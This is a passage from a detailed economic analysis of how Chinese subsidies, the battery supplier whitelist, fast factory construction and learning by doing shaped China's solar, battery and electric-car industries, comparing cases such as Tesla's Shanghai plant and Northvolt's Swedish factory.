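Other studies of innovation policy in China have raised the concern that many of the extra patents are of very low quality and may not reflect real invention. But the researchers found much the same effect when they weighted patents by how often later patents cited them, and no effect on design patents, the least valuable kind. Subsidies also led to more patents on manufacturing processes, and firms with more patents went on to produce more. These results make it fairly likely that the firms were really improving.

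The July 2026 version of the research suggests that subsidies added to the national total rather than just drawing firms away from other cities. When a neighbouring city introduced a subsidy, solar patents in a city rose by about 45% and revenue by about 85%. If unsubsidised neighbours benefited too, some of the cities in the artificial twins did better than they would have without any subsidies, and the main estimates are a little too low. However, the researchers acknowledge that subsidised cities were already on a mildly different path for some outcomes, and the twins cannot show whether officials acted because they knew that a local firm was about to expand.

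#### From cities to the whole country

City comparisons do not give a national total, so the researchers also built a model of the Chinese solar industry. In the model, firms decide whether to enter and whether to pay for an improvement that lowers their costs, and each improvement later helps other firms too. The researchers fitted the model to data from before the subsidies. They then estimated that subsidies of 16% for production, 12% for innovation and 8% for demand would have been needed to produce the effects observed in the cities. Finally, they ran the model again without the subsidies.

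The researchers estimate that city subsidies explain 40 to 50% of the changes in innovation, revenue and prices. Without the subsidies, innovation and revenue would each have grown by about 270% between 2006 and 2020. The subsidies added another 300 percentage points to innovation growth and 230 to revenue growth. The paper reports these additions as shares of 45% and 38%, apparently dividing them by the 2020 levels. Divided by total growth instead, the shares are about 53% and 46%.

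The claim that subsidies caused half of the fall in panel prices is weaker. It comes from a model in which prices fall by 25% without the subsidies and by 50% with them. According to the same paper, real panel prices fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019, and 25 percentage points would be closer to a quarter of that fall. The comparison is inexact because the model's price index is not quite the market price of a panel and the years differ slightly. But the model reproduces only part of the real fall, so its results can't establish that subsidies caused half of the total.

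Government support also contributed to the other half. The scenario without subsidies removes only what the cities paid and still includes the growth in demand at home and abroad, much of which existed because Germany, other European countries and later Beijing were paying for it.

The database also leaves out much of the early support. It includes only published policies that state an amount, and the first of these dates from 2007. Wuxi's 2001 investment in Suntech is missing, and so are loan guarantees that no regulation mentions. Since China became the largest solar cell producer in about 2008, the subsidies in the study can explain little of how it reached first place, but more of how it extended its lead.

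#### Was it worth the money?

Banares-Sanchez and colleagues estimate that each dollar of subsidy brought China $1.65 of benefit, or $3.24 including the value of lower carbon emissions. The $1.65 is manufacturers' extra revenue minus what the coal industry lost. The researchers count revenue rather than profit because firms spend most of it on Chinese workers, machines and materials. This overstates the benefit, since many of those workers and machines would otherwise have produced something else.

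Innovation subsidies look like the best value. With the same total budget, a policy concentrated on innovation would have returned $5.24 per dollar, against $1.69 for production subsidies alone and $1.04 for demand subsidies alone. This is because a firm that improves its process also helps its rivals, so it invests less in improvement than would be good for the industry. The ranking is plausible, but the size of the gap is speculative. No city ever offered an innovation subsidy without a production subsidy, so the estimate of its separate effect comes from the model. The hypothetical policy also raises the innovation subsidy from 12% in ten cities to 75% in all 358. If firms learn only half as much from each other as the model assumes, the estimated gain to consumers from the innovation-heavy policy falls from 52% to 27%.

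The study cannot show how producers outside China fared, because its model includes the rest of the world only as a customer. *The Power of Industrial Policy*, a preliminary paper by Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz (2025), reports that competition from subsidised Chinese firms reduced innovation. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues warn that older industries such as shipbuilding offer less room for learning, so a similar policy might achieve less there.

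### The battery whitelist

The state's most important contribution to the battery industry was a list of recommended suppliers. China's industry ministry issued standards for makers of car batteries in March 2015, and they took effect that May, according to *China annuls “white list” of recommended EV battery suppliers, MIIT* (Monika, 2019). The ministry then began to publish the names of firms that met the standards. Quartz reports that the list had 57 companies at its last update, in 2016, and that none were foreign.

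Applying for the list was officially voluntary, but the list had force because purchase subsidies were tied to it. The economist Shanjun Li dates this link from 2016 to 2019. If a carmaker chose foreign cells, its customers lost the subsidy. By CSIS's figures, the rebate was roughly $4,500 per eligible vehicle in 2018, a large part of the battery's cost. A Korean supplier could hardly offer a discount big enough to make up for that.

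Some accounts, including testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2019), say that a company needed 8 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of capacity to get on the list. That cannot be right for the list of 57, because those companies would then have had at least 456 GWh of capacity in total. CATL's 12 GWh was 27% of Chinese production in 2017, according to China Daily's *Powerful CATL dominates electric car battery sector*, so the whole country made only about 44 GWh that year.

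LG Chem and Samsung SDI had been preparing to expand in China. In 2015 LG opened a factory in Nanjing that could make batteries for more than 100,000 electric cars. LG never got on the list, and in 2017 it sold the factory to the Chinese carmaker Geely. Baek's *Korean battery makers losing momentum in China* reports that the Korean makers' Chinese plants ran at 10% of capacity that year and that a joint venture of a third Korean company, SK Innovation, stopped production. The Korean makers switched some of their Chinese production to exports, according to South China Morning Post's *LG and Samsung take heart as China flags more open car battery*.

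The first lists left Korean firms out before Seoul announced, in July 2016, that it would host THAAD, an American missile-defence system. The exclusion therefore cannot have begun as punishment for that decision, as many people in Korea believed, though the quarrel may have prolonged it or made it stricter.

Meanwhile, the Chinese makers grew fast, helped by demand for electric buses and trucks. CATL's share of the world market doubled from 7.2% to 14.4% in early 2018, though Baek doesn't make clear whether the 7.2% is from 2016 or 2017. CATL's shipments rose 261% and BYD's rose 181%. Over the previous year, LG's share fell from 13.8% to 10.6%, and Samsung's from 6.8% to 5.6%.

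In China, CATL had 27% of production in 2017 and 41% of the market in 2018. China Daily reported that CATL and BYD together had more than 60% by mid-2019, which suggests BYD had roughly a fifth. CATL's founder, Zeng Yuqun, knew how much the company owed to the government. In an internal email in 2017, he alluded to a Chinese saying that even a pig will fly in a typhoon, and asked what would happen once the wind had passed.

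The ministry scrapped the list on 21 June 2019. By then Chinese producers had had several years to build up their sales without fierce competition, as Argus Media's *China keeps EV sector shut for Korean battery producers* put it. Chinese car buyers bore part of the cost, and Barwick, Kwon and colleagues estimate in *Drive Down the Cost* that the policy would have harmed China overall if it had come five years later.

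### What China spent on electric cars

The most widely quoted figure for Chinese support to electric cars is $230.9 billion from 2009 to 2023, which the think tank CSIS published in June 2024. *China's EV Sector*, a set of CSIS slides by Kennedy, breaks the figure down by type and year. The table groups those years into periods and gives amounts in billions of dollars. Some rows are off by 0.1 or 0.2 because of rounding.

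| Type of support | 2009–2017 | 2018–2020 | 2021–2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales tax exemption | 10.8 | 20.7 | 86.2 | 117.6 |
| Buyer rebates | 37.8 | 11.1 | 16.6 | 65.7 |
| Research and development | 2.0 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| Government purchases | 7.8 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 18.0 |
| Charging and other infrastructure | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| All | 60.7 | 49.0 | 121.1 | 230.8 |

Nearly 80% of the money went to buyers as rebates or tax exemptions. Some of it helped sell foreign brands, since Tesla's Shanghai-built cars also qualified.

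More than half of the total also dates from 2021 or later. By then China had led the world in electric-car sales in nearly every year since 2016, so the full $231 billion overstates what it cost to gain that lead. The total was about $110 billion at the end of 2020. Early support was small in absolute terms but large for the size of the industry, at 42% of the value of electric-car sales in 2009–2017. That share fell to 11% by 2023, and support per vehicle fell from $13,860 in 2018 to less than $4,800 in 2023.

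The sales tax exemption is the largest and least certain item. CSIS puts it at $30.3 billion in 2022 and $39.6 billion in 2023, but the Chinese tax authority reported $13.0 billion and $17.2 billion. CSIS kept its own numbers because the tax authority had not published figures for earlier years or explained its method. If the official figures were right, and the same proportional gap held in every year, total support for 2009–2023 would be about $164 billion.

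The true total could also be much higher, because CSIS left out cheap land, electricity and credit, local rebate schemes, city shareholdings such as Hefei's in NIO, and all support to battery makers and their suppliers. CSIS thinks these together might rival the amount it counted. CATL alone reported $809 million in government subsidies in 2023, up from $77 million in 2018, but that was less than 2% of its 2023 revenue of about 400 billion yuan. Direct payments mattered much less to CATL than having customers who could get a subsidy only if they bought Chinese cells.

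### Did subsidy or competition do more?

Those who credit subsidies can point out that private investors who had to bear their own losses would have stopped building much earlier. According to CSIS, China had about 200 electric-car makers after fifteen years of support, and few of them were profitable. Its battery-cell plants ran at less than 40% of capacity in 2023. Public money also contributed to better technology. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, in *Industrial Policies and Innovation*, find that a 10% increase in financial incentives for carmakers and battery producers leads to about 4% more electric-car innovation.

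Subsidies may partly explain the low prices. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argues in *The Impact of China’s Production Surge on Innovation in the Global Solar* (2020) that China's subsidised expansion made panels cheap but undermined promising alternative technologies. On this view, China's victory does not show that its firms were better.

The first argument for crediting competition is that incumbents had subsidies too. The German scheme paid for German, Japanese and Chinese panels, and Germany also gave investment grants to solar factories in its eastern states, where Q-Cells was based. American buyers of electric cars could get a tax credit of up to $7,500, more than the average Chinese support per vehicle in 2023. Subsidy also failed to produce winners elsewhere in the Chinese car industry. The government spent decades promoting joint ventures and state-owned carmakers, yet private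 companies such as BYD, Geely and Xpeng led the recent progress.

Some of the catching up happened before the big subsidies. China was about ten years behind Japan in lithium-ion batteries and electric drives in 2000 and less than two years behind by 2005, according to *How China Beat the US in Electric Vehicle Manufacturing* in Issues in Science and Technology. The article credits a state research programme, the growth of consumer electronics and the rise of BYD. Incumbents also made mistakes. Mazzocco (2023) notes in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that many established carmakers dismissed electric cars until recently, while their Chinese competitors quickly saw the opportunity.

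Subsidies created much of the competition, so it is hard to separate their effects. Dozens of cities wanted their own champion, and together they funded far more entrants than a cautious national planner or a private investor would have. Those entrants then had to compete for customers. Subsidies are probably the main reason China built so many factories so early. They explain much less about why BYD succeeded when most other car firms with access to the same rebates did not.

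Solar firms faced competition from the start because their customers were abroad, while the state played a more decisive role in batteries. But in 2023, four years after the whitelist ended and in the first year without national purchase rebates, CATL had 43% of the Chinese market, slightly more than in 2018 under full protection. By then, it no longer needed the whitelist to keep its customers.

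## How factory capacity grew so fast

Subsidies and a protected market gave Chinese firms reasons to build factories. How fast their total capacity could grow depended on how long each factory took to build and how many firms were building at once.

A new factory goes through much the same steps whatever it makes. The firm finds a site, gets permits and puts up a building. It orders machines, usually long before the building is finished, and the machine makers deliver, install and adjust them. The plant then starts trial production and ramps up to full output by raising its utilisation and its yield, the share of units that work. This ramp-up can take longer than all the earlier steps together.

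Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or 6 to 9 months at best. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. These times don't include the period after opening when a plant is still learning to run well.

### Tesla in Shanghai

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai is the usual example of how quickly factories are built in China. Tesla received approval for it in July 2018 (Caixin Global, 2021). A public consultation on the environmental impact opened on 24 October and lasted ten working days, and the city's permit let construction begin after 29 December (Wikipedia, *Gigafactory Shanghai*). Builders broke ground in January 2019 and finished the building in July. By October, ten months after groundbreaking, the plant was making complete cars on a trial basis and was ready for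 production (Tesla, *Q3 2019 Update*, 2019).

Ten months from groundbreaking to a plant ready for production is a safer figure than the eight months to trial production that Denain and Rivière give. Eight months could be right, because Tesla did not say when the trials began, but it may come from a different measurement. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* counts 168 working days (about eight months) from permits to a finished plant.

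Both figures leave out the beginning and end of the process, which took about 18 months from approval to the first customer deliveries. In October Tesla still needed a manufacturing licence. It delivered the first 15 cars to its own employees on 30 December and planned to start customer deliveries in January, according to Fortune's *Tesla Just Delivered Its First China-Built Cars in Shanghai* (2019). Sixth Tone reported that Tesla aimed to make at least 1,000 cars a week by the end of 2019, about a third of the plant's initial capacity of 150,000 a year.

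Tesla could move quickly partly because it already made the same car in California and knew which steps caused trouble. It built the Shanghai plant for about 65% less per unit of capacity than its American Model 3 lines. Its suppliers were getting ready at the same time. LG Chem had begun mass production of the battery cells, and the glass maker Saint-Gobain had started trial production at a new factory in Shanghai, according to Pandaily's *Tesla Shanghai Factory Ready for Production*.

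Tesla later built a second Shanghai plant even faster. The plant, which makes large grid batteries called Megapacks, began operating nine months after groundbreaking in May 2024, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025). But it assembles batteries from finished cells, which is much easier than making the cells.

### Northvolt in Sweden

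Northvolt, which two former Tesla executives founded in 2016, tried to do the harder job of building a battery cell factory in Europe. It announced the plan in March 2017 and chose Skellefteå, a town in northern Sweden. The ground was ready in June 2019, and the plant assembled its first cell in December 2021, according to Millar (2024), *Declaration of Scott Millar*, a statement that Northvolt's financial adviser made to an American bankruptcy court. Getting from prepared ground to first product took 30 months, about three times as long as Tesla needed in Shanghai.

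Northvolt's bigger failure came after its plant opened. The plant had a capacity of 16 GWh a year but made less than 1% of that in 2023, according to Financial Times figures in Bits&Chips' *Northvolt bankruptcy deals major blow to Europe's battery ambitions*. In its best week, in September 2024, it made 60,000 cells, almost three years after its first cell. By then BMW had cancelled a €2 billion order because of quality problems, according to Fortune (2024). Global Construction Review's *European battery champion Northvolt files for bankruptcy* reported that the plant was still making less than 1 GWh a year when Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025. One GWh is enough for about 20,000 average cars, according to an estimate in Fortune (2025). Production stopped on 30 June, according to Evertiq's *Production stops at Northvolt's battery plant* (2025).

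Fortune (2025) puts Northvolt's funding commitments at $15 billion. According to the court statement, the company had raised just over $8 billion by January 2024, and lenders never paid out a further $5 billion loan. Even $8 billion should have been enough to get one factory working.

The statement attributes the bankruptcy partly to slower electric-car sales in 2023 and to Asian producers, who kept expanding and pushing prices down. Weak demand can hardly have been the main problem, though, because Northvolt had about $55 billion in orders and could not make the cells. Peter Carlsson, its co-founder and chief executive, blamed the pandemic, a workforce drawn from many countries, and difficult relations with Chinese and Korean equipment makers, for whom Northvolt was the first Western customer. He also said he should probably have slowed the expansion. Northvolt announced a large factory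 in Germany three months after making its first cell in Skellefteå, and another in Canada in September 2023, when the Skellefteå factory was producing almost nothing.

Unnamed insiders close to the Chinese suppliers are harsher about Northvolt in KrASIA's *Northvolt's fall*. They describe a production line that reached the factory in 2019, ran once, then sat in a warehouse until 2022 because there were no raw materials for it. Chinese engineers came on tourist visas and had to leave every three months, and during the pandemic they couldn't come at all. One Chinese executive claims his side can raise a battery factory's yield to 96% in four months, while Northvolt took four years to reach 70%.

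These insiders had an incentive to blame the customer, and 96% in four months sounds like a best case. But their account is consistent with Carlsson's on the most important point. Northvolt bought the machines without getting enough of the know-how that Chinese solar firms had received with their turnkey lines. It then had too little time with the people who could have taught its staff.

Low yield is ruinous in battery making because a scrapped cell uses as much material as a good one. For each cell it can sell, a plant buys material for 1.04 cells at a yield of 96%, 1.43 at 70% and two at 50%, although recycling recovers some of the loss. Nemanja Mikac, who runs a Serbian battery company, said in a discussion reported by Energy-Storage.news that free land and free energy would not be enough for a plant that scraps more than half of what it makes.

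Other European battery projects also failed or stalled. Britishvolt collapsed in 2023 before opening its factory, and ACC, a joint venture backed by Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz, halted work on plants in Germany and Italy. Europe does have working cell factories, but foreign companies own many of them, which suggests that inexperience held these projects back more than their location did.

The contrast between Shanghai and Skellefteå exaggerates the difference between China and the West, because Tesla was an incumbent assembling a car it already made, while Northvolt was a late entrant learning a more difficult process. Western carmakers can also be quick when they already have a building and a trained workforce. Denain and Rivière found that a full refit of an American car plant can take 6 to 10 months, and that Ford converted its Louisville factory to electric cars in 8 to 10 months. Slow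 permits and construction may explain much of the extra time before a Western plant opens, but not why Northvolt's output stayed so low for three years after its factory opened.

### How fast output doubled

Solar cell lines started up faster than battery lines. In 2009 Trina Solar obtained a $303 million credit line from a group of Chinese banks, including $269 million for expansion, according to Nahm. In 2010 its cell capacity rose from 600 megawatts (MW) to 1,200 MW, and it made 973 MW of cells. If the capacity figures are for the end of each year and no line exceeded its rating, the old lines made at most 600 MW and the new ones at least 373 MW. That is 62% of what the new lines could make in a full year, so they must have been running by about May. Trina therefore went from loan to volume production in less than a year and a half, and possibly much less. A Western firm starting from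 an empty site could have spent two years on construction alone.

Chinese solar firms grew by 76% a year, a rate that doubles output every 1.23 years. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, its doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), which here is 0.693 / 0.565.

| | Period | Growth over the period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, Chinese firms | 2004–2013 | About 160-fold | 76% | 15 months |
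| Vehicle batteries made in China | 2017–2025 | About 20-fold | About 46% | About 22 months |
| Electric cars made in China | 2013–2024 | About 720-fold | 82% | 14 months |

The battery figure is a rough estimate. China made about 44 GWh of vehicle batteries in 2017. Electric and hybrid vehicles worldwide used 933.5 GWh of batteries in the first ten months of 2025, or about 1,120 GWh a year. China makes roughly 80% of the world's cells, which puts its output at about 900 GWh a year. If its share were 75%, the doubling time would be less than a month longer.

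Battery output may have grown as fast as the others did at the same stage. Its series starts when the industry was already large, and growth rates usually fall as an industry gets bigger. Chinese electric-car output, for example, rose by only about a quarter in 2025, and at that rate it would take about three years to double. Solar capacity grew fastest. Nahm reports that it more than doubled every year from 2006 to 2010.

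### Many builders at once

If each plant takes a year to build, an industry can double its capacity in a year only if it has as much capacity under construction as in operation. China managed this because many firms were building at once, each with its own loans, managers and local government.

A single planned programme could in principle order as many factories, but it would have good reasons not to, the most important being that new capacity lowers prices. Suppose buyers take 10 GW of panels a year, and one more gigawatt of supply lowers the price by 5%. A newcomer who builds the extra gigawatt earns 95% of the old price on it. A firm that already sells 5 GW earns the same on the new panels but loses 5% on its existing sales, so its gain is only 70% of the old price of a gigawatt. A monopolist selling all 10 GW would gain just 45%. So a newcomer will build in some cases where an established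 firm or a planner would wait.

Firms also don't know how much their competitors are building. Each plans new factories when prices are high, and the factories all open together a year or two later. Rhodium Group's *Worlds Apart* describes this in the most recent solar boom. Plants announced between 2020 and 2022 began to open in 2023, just as spending on more plants peaked.

Having many builders also protects total capacity against the failure of any one company. Suntech, one of the largest Chinese solar firms, went bankrupt in 2013, and the industry kept growing. Northvolt was Europe's best hope for a major battery maker of its own, so its collapse left a much larger gap.

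This approach leads to overcapacity. According to Nahm, utilisation in Chinese solar plants fell from just over 60% in 2009 to just under 50% in 2011. Trina, though, used 82% of its cell capacity in 2011, and it added another 500 MW in 2012. Local governments were still arranging credit for such expansion.

Building in a cluster of similar firms also shortened most of the steps. A nearby machine maker can send engineers during installation and replace a faulty part quickly, while Northvolt had to fly precision parts in from China. A new plant can hire people who have already run the same machines for a neighbour, and it can buy whatever it doesn't yet make. Trina made nearly all its own wafers in 2009, but in 2011 it produced 1,557 MW of cells and only 971 MW of wafers, so it must have got more than a third of its wafers from elsewhere. This let it expand its cell plants without waiting for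 its wafer plants to catch up.

### The polysilicon shortage

In the mid-2000s the solar industry ran out of polysilicon, so firms could not rely on buying it from others. A polysilicon factory needs reactors, gas handling and a large power supply, and it takes much longer to build than a module line. Schmid allowed two years for its Chinese customer's polysilicon factory, while Teamtechnik equipped Yingli's module plants in about two months.

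This difference matters a great deal in a fast-growing industry. Chinese solar capacity was more than doubling each year, so when a silicon plant that took two years to build opened, the industry was over four times as large as when the plant was ordered. Established silicon producers were also cautious about expanding, because they had long sold mainly to chipmakers and could not be sure that demand dependent on German subsidies would last.

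When Germany improved its solar subsidies in 2004, demand for panels jumped and silicon supply could not keep up. The spot price of polysilicon is usually said to have risen from around $30 a kilogram in 2003 to more than $400 in 2008. Most buyers had long-term contracts and paid less, but the shortage still shifted profits up the supply chain. In 2007 polysilicon makers earned nearly six times as much profit as module makers.

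Chinese output kept growing quickly through the shortage, partly because firms used less new silicon by sawing thinner wafers and melting down scrap from the chip industry. High prices led many companies, in China and elsewhere, to build polysilicon plants. These opened around the time of the financial crisis, and by the end of 2009 the spot price had fallen below $100. Some panel makers, including Suntech, had signed long contracts at boom prices and were now paying far more for silicon than their competitors.

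The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the early 2020s. Nahm, writing in January 2023, cites an IEA estimate that the world's solar production capacity was as much as double demand, yet polysilicon was still in tight supply. Adding module factories could not produce many more panels, because the slowest stage of the supply chain limited output.

### The building boom ends

Chinese investment in clean-technology factories rose from $37 billion in 2018 to $189 billion in 2023, according to Rhodium Group. The total covers solar, wind, batteries, electric cars, battery minerals and some low-carbon industrial products. By 2025, investment had fallen nearly 70%, to around $60 billion. Solar investment fell the most, by 80%, to $16 billion.

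Earlier building caused much of this decline. Panel prices fell by 60% between 2022 and 2024, which left firms with less money and little reason to expand. The government also made expansion harder by requiring companies, from 2024, to fund at least 30% of the cost of a new solar factory with their own equity. This limited the borrowing that had financed earlier booms.

Capacity is still growing despite lower investment, but more slowly. China can already make about 1,500 GW of solar cells a year and has another 458 GW under construction. Companies have announced a further 1,300 GW but have not started work on it, and much of it may never be built because so many existing lines are idle. Batteries have better prospects because power grids have become a second large market. Announcements of new battery cell factories rose 33% in 2025, though they were still less than half their 2022 peak.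 Nearly two-thirds of the announced battery investment was for energy storage.

American investment also rose and then fell, but it produced less. It grew from $9 billion in 2021 to $50 billion in 2024, after Congress introduced generous tax credits, then fell by 17% in 2025 as the government withdrew much of its support. Companies cancelled 24 projects worth $22.5 billion that year, nearly all of them in the electric-car supply chain. American firms cut back while they were still building their first large wave of factories, whereas Chinese firms did so when they already had more factories than they could use.

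## How production experience lowered costs

Chinese firms built factories quickly, but the incumbents had been running theirs for longer. That experience should have given them an advantage, because firms usually get better at making a product the more of it they make. Learning by doing is the fall in unit cost that comes from a producer's own accumulated production. How well it protects an incumbent depends on how large the fall is and how much of it newcomers can achieve in other ways.

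In a battery plant, learning mostly means adjusting the process. According to Barwick and colleagues, a cell line has hundreds of settings that engineers tune largely from experience, and tiny impurities in the materials can ruin the cells. Tesla and Panasonic's factory in Nevada scrapped 80–90% of its output after it opened in 2017, and took years to get that down to 15%. Panasonic had been making lithium-ion cells for about two decades by then, so it evidently couldn't transfer all its experience to the new plant.

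### Wright's law

Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, noticed in the 1930s that aeroplanes took less labour to build as output accumulated. Wright's law puts this in a formula:

C(x) = C₁ × x^(−b)

Here C₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is cumulative output (the number of units made so far), C(x) is the unit cost at that point, and b sets how fast cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever the starting point. The learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.322, the learning rate is 20%, and a product that costs $100 after 1,000 units costs $80 after 2,000, $64 after 4,000 and $51 after 8,000. Each doubling takes twice as many additional units as the last, so a firm can cut its unit cost by 20% with the fewest units when it is starting out.

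The usual estimate for solar modules is that costs have fallen about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production since the 1970s, a figure that *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) cites from earlier studies. For lithium-ion cells, *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020) estimates a fall per doubling of 20% for all cells and 24% for cylindrical ones between 1992 and 2016. The research firm BloombergNEF puts the battery rate at about 18%, according to Full Stack Economics' *Why battery costs have plunged 89 percent since 2010*.

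These figures are less certain than their agreement suggests. Learning rates in earlier battery studies ranged from 14% to 30%, mainly because the studies used different price data. Extending those price series gave dates from 2015 to 2042 for cells to reach $20 per kilowatt-hour (kWh). Ziegler and Trancik narrowed the range by tracing the data to the original sources where they could and combining them. But the learning rate also depends on which improvements are counted. Cells became smaller for the energy they store as well as cheaper, and including both changes raised the learning rates to 27% and 31%.

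The estimated learning rate also depends on the years chosen. Solar modules cost about $100 per watt in 1975 and about $0.25 in 2025, both in 2024 dollars, according to a chart by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues. Real prices fell 91% between 2004 and 2019. Installed capacity worldwide grew from roughly 4 GW at the end of 2004 to 630 GW at the end of 2019, or about 7.3 doublings. A learning rate of 20% would have lowered prices by 80% over that period, so a 91% fall requires a rate of about 28%. Shrinking profit margins may explain part of the difference, since they make prices fall faster than costs.

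### Why the raw curve overstates learning

A curve drawn through prices and cumulative output shows only that prices fell as output rose. Over the same period, factories got bigger, laboratories found better designs, some materials became cheaper, and equipment makers brought in techniques from other industries. Lower prices also raise output, because cheaper panels sell better.

The battery data cannot separate these explanations. Ziegler and Trancik found that the same cell prices fit a fall of 13% a year, a fall of 40% with each doubling of patent filings, or a fall of 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. The yearly rate and the output rate give the same prices if cumulative output doubles every 1.6 years, and differ only if that pace changes. If a doubling took four years instead, prices would fall by 20% over that time under the output rate and by 43% under the yearly rate.

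Plotting cost against output can greatly overstate how much production experience lowers costs. Suppose each doubling of output lowers cost by 9.2%, and everything else lowers it by 8% a year. If output doubles every 1.6 years, cost falls by about 20% per doubling, so the plot would show a learning rate more than twice the true one.

A late entrant can read published research, buy cheaper materials and order the latest machines more easily than it can gain years of practice.

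### What made solar modules cheaper

Kavlak and colleagues calculated the cost of a module from its parts rather than fitting a curve. Their model adds up the cost of silicon, other materials such as glass and metal paste, and costs that depend on plant size, such as labour, electricity and depreciation. It then divides the total by the module's power and by the yield. They collected data for 1980, 2001 and 2012, when a typical module cost $29.07, $4.08 and $1.08 per watt respectively, in 2015 dollars.

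The credit is hard to divide because the improvements multiply each other. A more efficient cell, for example, gets more power from the same silicon, but that saves less money if silicon has already become cheap. The researchers therefore multiplied a typical value of each cost during the period by the logarithm of the factor by which each variable changed, which gives contributions that add up to the whole change in cost. Efficiency rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001, and ln(13/8) is about 0.49. The typical values of the three costs add up to about $12.30 per watt, so efficiency gets credit for roughly $6 of the $25 fall.

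| Source of the fall in module cost | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient modules | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper non-silicon materials | 22% | 14% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon for a given wafer area | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger plants | 8% | 36% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in plant costs | −5% | 4% |

The researchers then sorted these changes by cause. They attribute 59% of the fall from 1980 to 2012 to research and development, 22% to economies of scale and only 7% to learning by doing. Most of the rest came from cheaper silicon, which they attribute to the chip industry. For 2001–2012 alone, their estimates are about 43% for research, 47% for scale and 7% for learning.

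The 7% figure for learning is probably too low, because it covers only the rise in yield. The researchers count an improvement as learning if it was small and came from routine production, and as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental line. The two are hard to separate in China, where solar firms made many of their improvements on ordinary production lines. If all the savings from larger wafers and lower silicon use counted as learning, its share would be 32%, and about two-thirds of the fall in cost would still have come from other causes.

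The share of the cost decline due to larger plants is also uncertain. In an earlier study, Gregory Nemet attributed 46% of the decline between 1980 and 2001 to larger plants, compared with Kavlak and colleagues' 8%. His estimate is higher partly because he let every cost depend on plant size. Kavlak and colleagues apply the effect only to costs other than materials, which they assume fall by 17% each time a plant doubles in size.

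The annual output of a typical solar panel factory grew from 13 megawatts in 2001 to 1,000 in 2012, as Chinese firms overtook the incumbents. A newcomer with a large enough loan can build a 1,000-megawatt factory without first building a small one. Firms with enough money could therefore achieve much of the cost reduction of those years without long experience. Chinese banks and city governments were willing to provide that money, so the incumbents' longer experience gave them little protection.

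Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the solar market, such as Germany's guaranteed prices, caused about 60% of the fall in cost by encouraging private research and larger plants as well as learning. That figure assumes that half of the gains from research came from private firms. If none did, the share would still be roughly a third.

### Measuring learning in batteries

Barwick, Kwon, Li and Zahur made the most careful attempt to isolate learning by doing in any of the three industries. They collected yearly sales of electric-car models in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020, covering about 95% of the world market. They also had data on each model's battery supplier and the subsidy available to its buyers.

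Battery suppliers keep their costs secret, so Barwick and colleagues inferred them from car prices. A car's price consists of the cost of the battery, the cost of the rest of the car, the battery maker's markup and the carmaker's markup. The carmaker's markup depends on how buyers react to price, and the researchers estimate that a 1% price increase reduces a typical model's sales by about 3.5%. They used a model of how the two companies bargain to estimate the battery maker's markup at about $117 per kWh, compared with the average of $83 that CATL reported for 2015–2020. The two figures are close enough to make the method believable, but not the exact cost levels. The learning rate depends on how costs changed rather than on their level, and it hardly changed when the researchers tried other assumptions about bargaining.

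Comparing suppliers with more and less experience would have given the wrong answer. An efficient supplier has low costs, so it sells a lot and gains experience. Low cost and long experience would go together even if nobody learned anything. The researchers therefore needed differences in experience unrelated to efficiency, and they found them in government policy.

If two battery makers are equally good but one supplies cars that get larger subsidies, that one sells more and gains experience faster. China's subsidies jumped at certain driving ranges, where there is no reason for a car's cost to jump. The whitelist gave domestic suppliers another burst of sales. The researchers used these policies to predict how much experience each supplier would gain, then checked whether costs fell faster for suppliers whose predicted experience rose faster.

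In the current abstract of their battery study, Barwick and colleagues report a learning rate of 9.2%, meaning that costs fall by 9.2% each time cumulative output doubles. According to SCCEI, learning explains 42% of the fall in battery costs, and industry-wide technological progress explains another 34%. Learning at this modest rate can have such a large effect because output doubled several times. Five doublings at 9.2% lower costs by 38%.

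The estimated learning rate differs between versions. *Hyuk-soo Kwon, University of Chicago* (2024), a seminar notice from the university's energy policy institute, EPIC, gives 8.6%. The January 2025 version gives 7.5% and attributes about 36% of the fall in costs to learning and 40% to technological progress. A range of 7 to 10% seems safest.

The January version also shows that the learning rate falls as the calculation includes other causes of savings. The rate was 13% with only experience and the basic features of each car, about 9% after allowing for steady progress across the whole industry, and 7.5% after also allowing for plant size, input costs and carmakers' own experience. Adding suppliers' patents made almost no further difference, which suggests that practice in the factory and formal invention are separate sources of savings.

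By comparison, Barwick and colleagues cite estimates of about 30% for aircraft in 1970–1984, 20% for chips in 1974–1992 and 5–8% for chips in 2004–2015.

The most doubtful assumption is that the policies affected battery costs only by increasing sales. Chinese local governments may have given domestic battery makers more cheap land and credit in the same years as the whitelist. If so, the method would attribute some of the resulting cost reduction to learning.

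How much firms learn from one another is also uncertain. The study estimates that a firm learns only 4.4% as much from a battery made by a rival in the same country as from one it makes itself, but this figure is imprecise. Even at that rate, rivals' production would account for 56% of the learning at suppliers outside the top six, because their rivals made so many more batteries than they did. The study could not separate learning that spread between countries from general progress over time, because the two would look the same. Some of the 34% that it attributes to industry-wide technology may therefore be learning from production in other countries.

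### Why the whitelist had to come early

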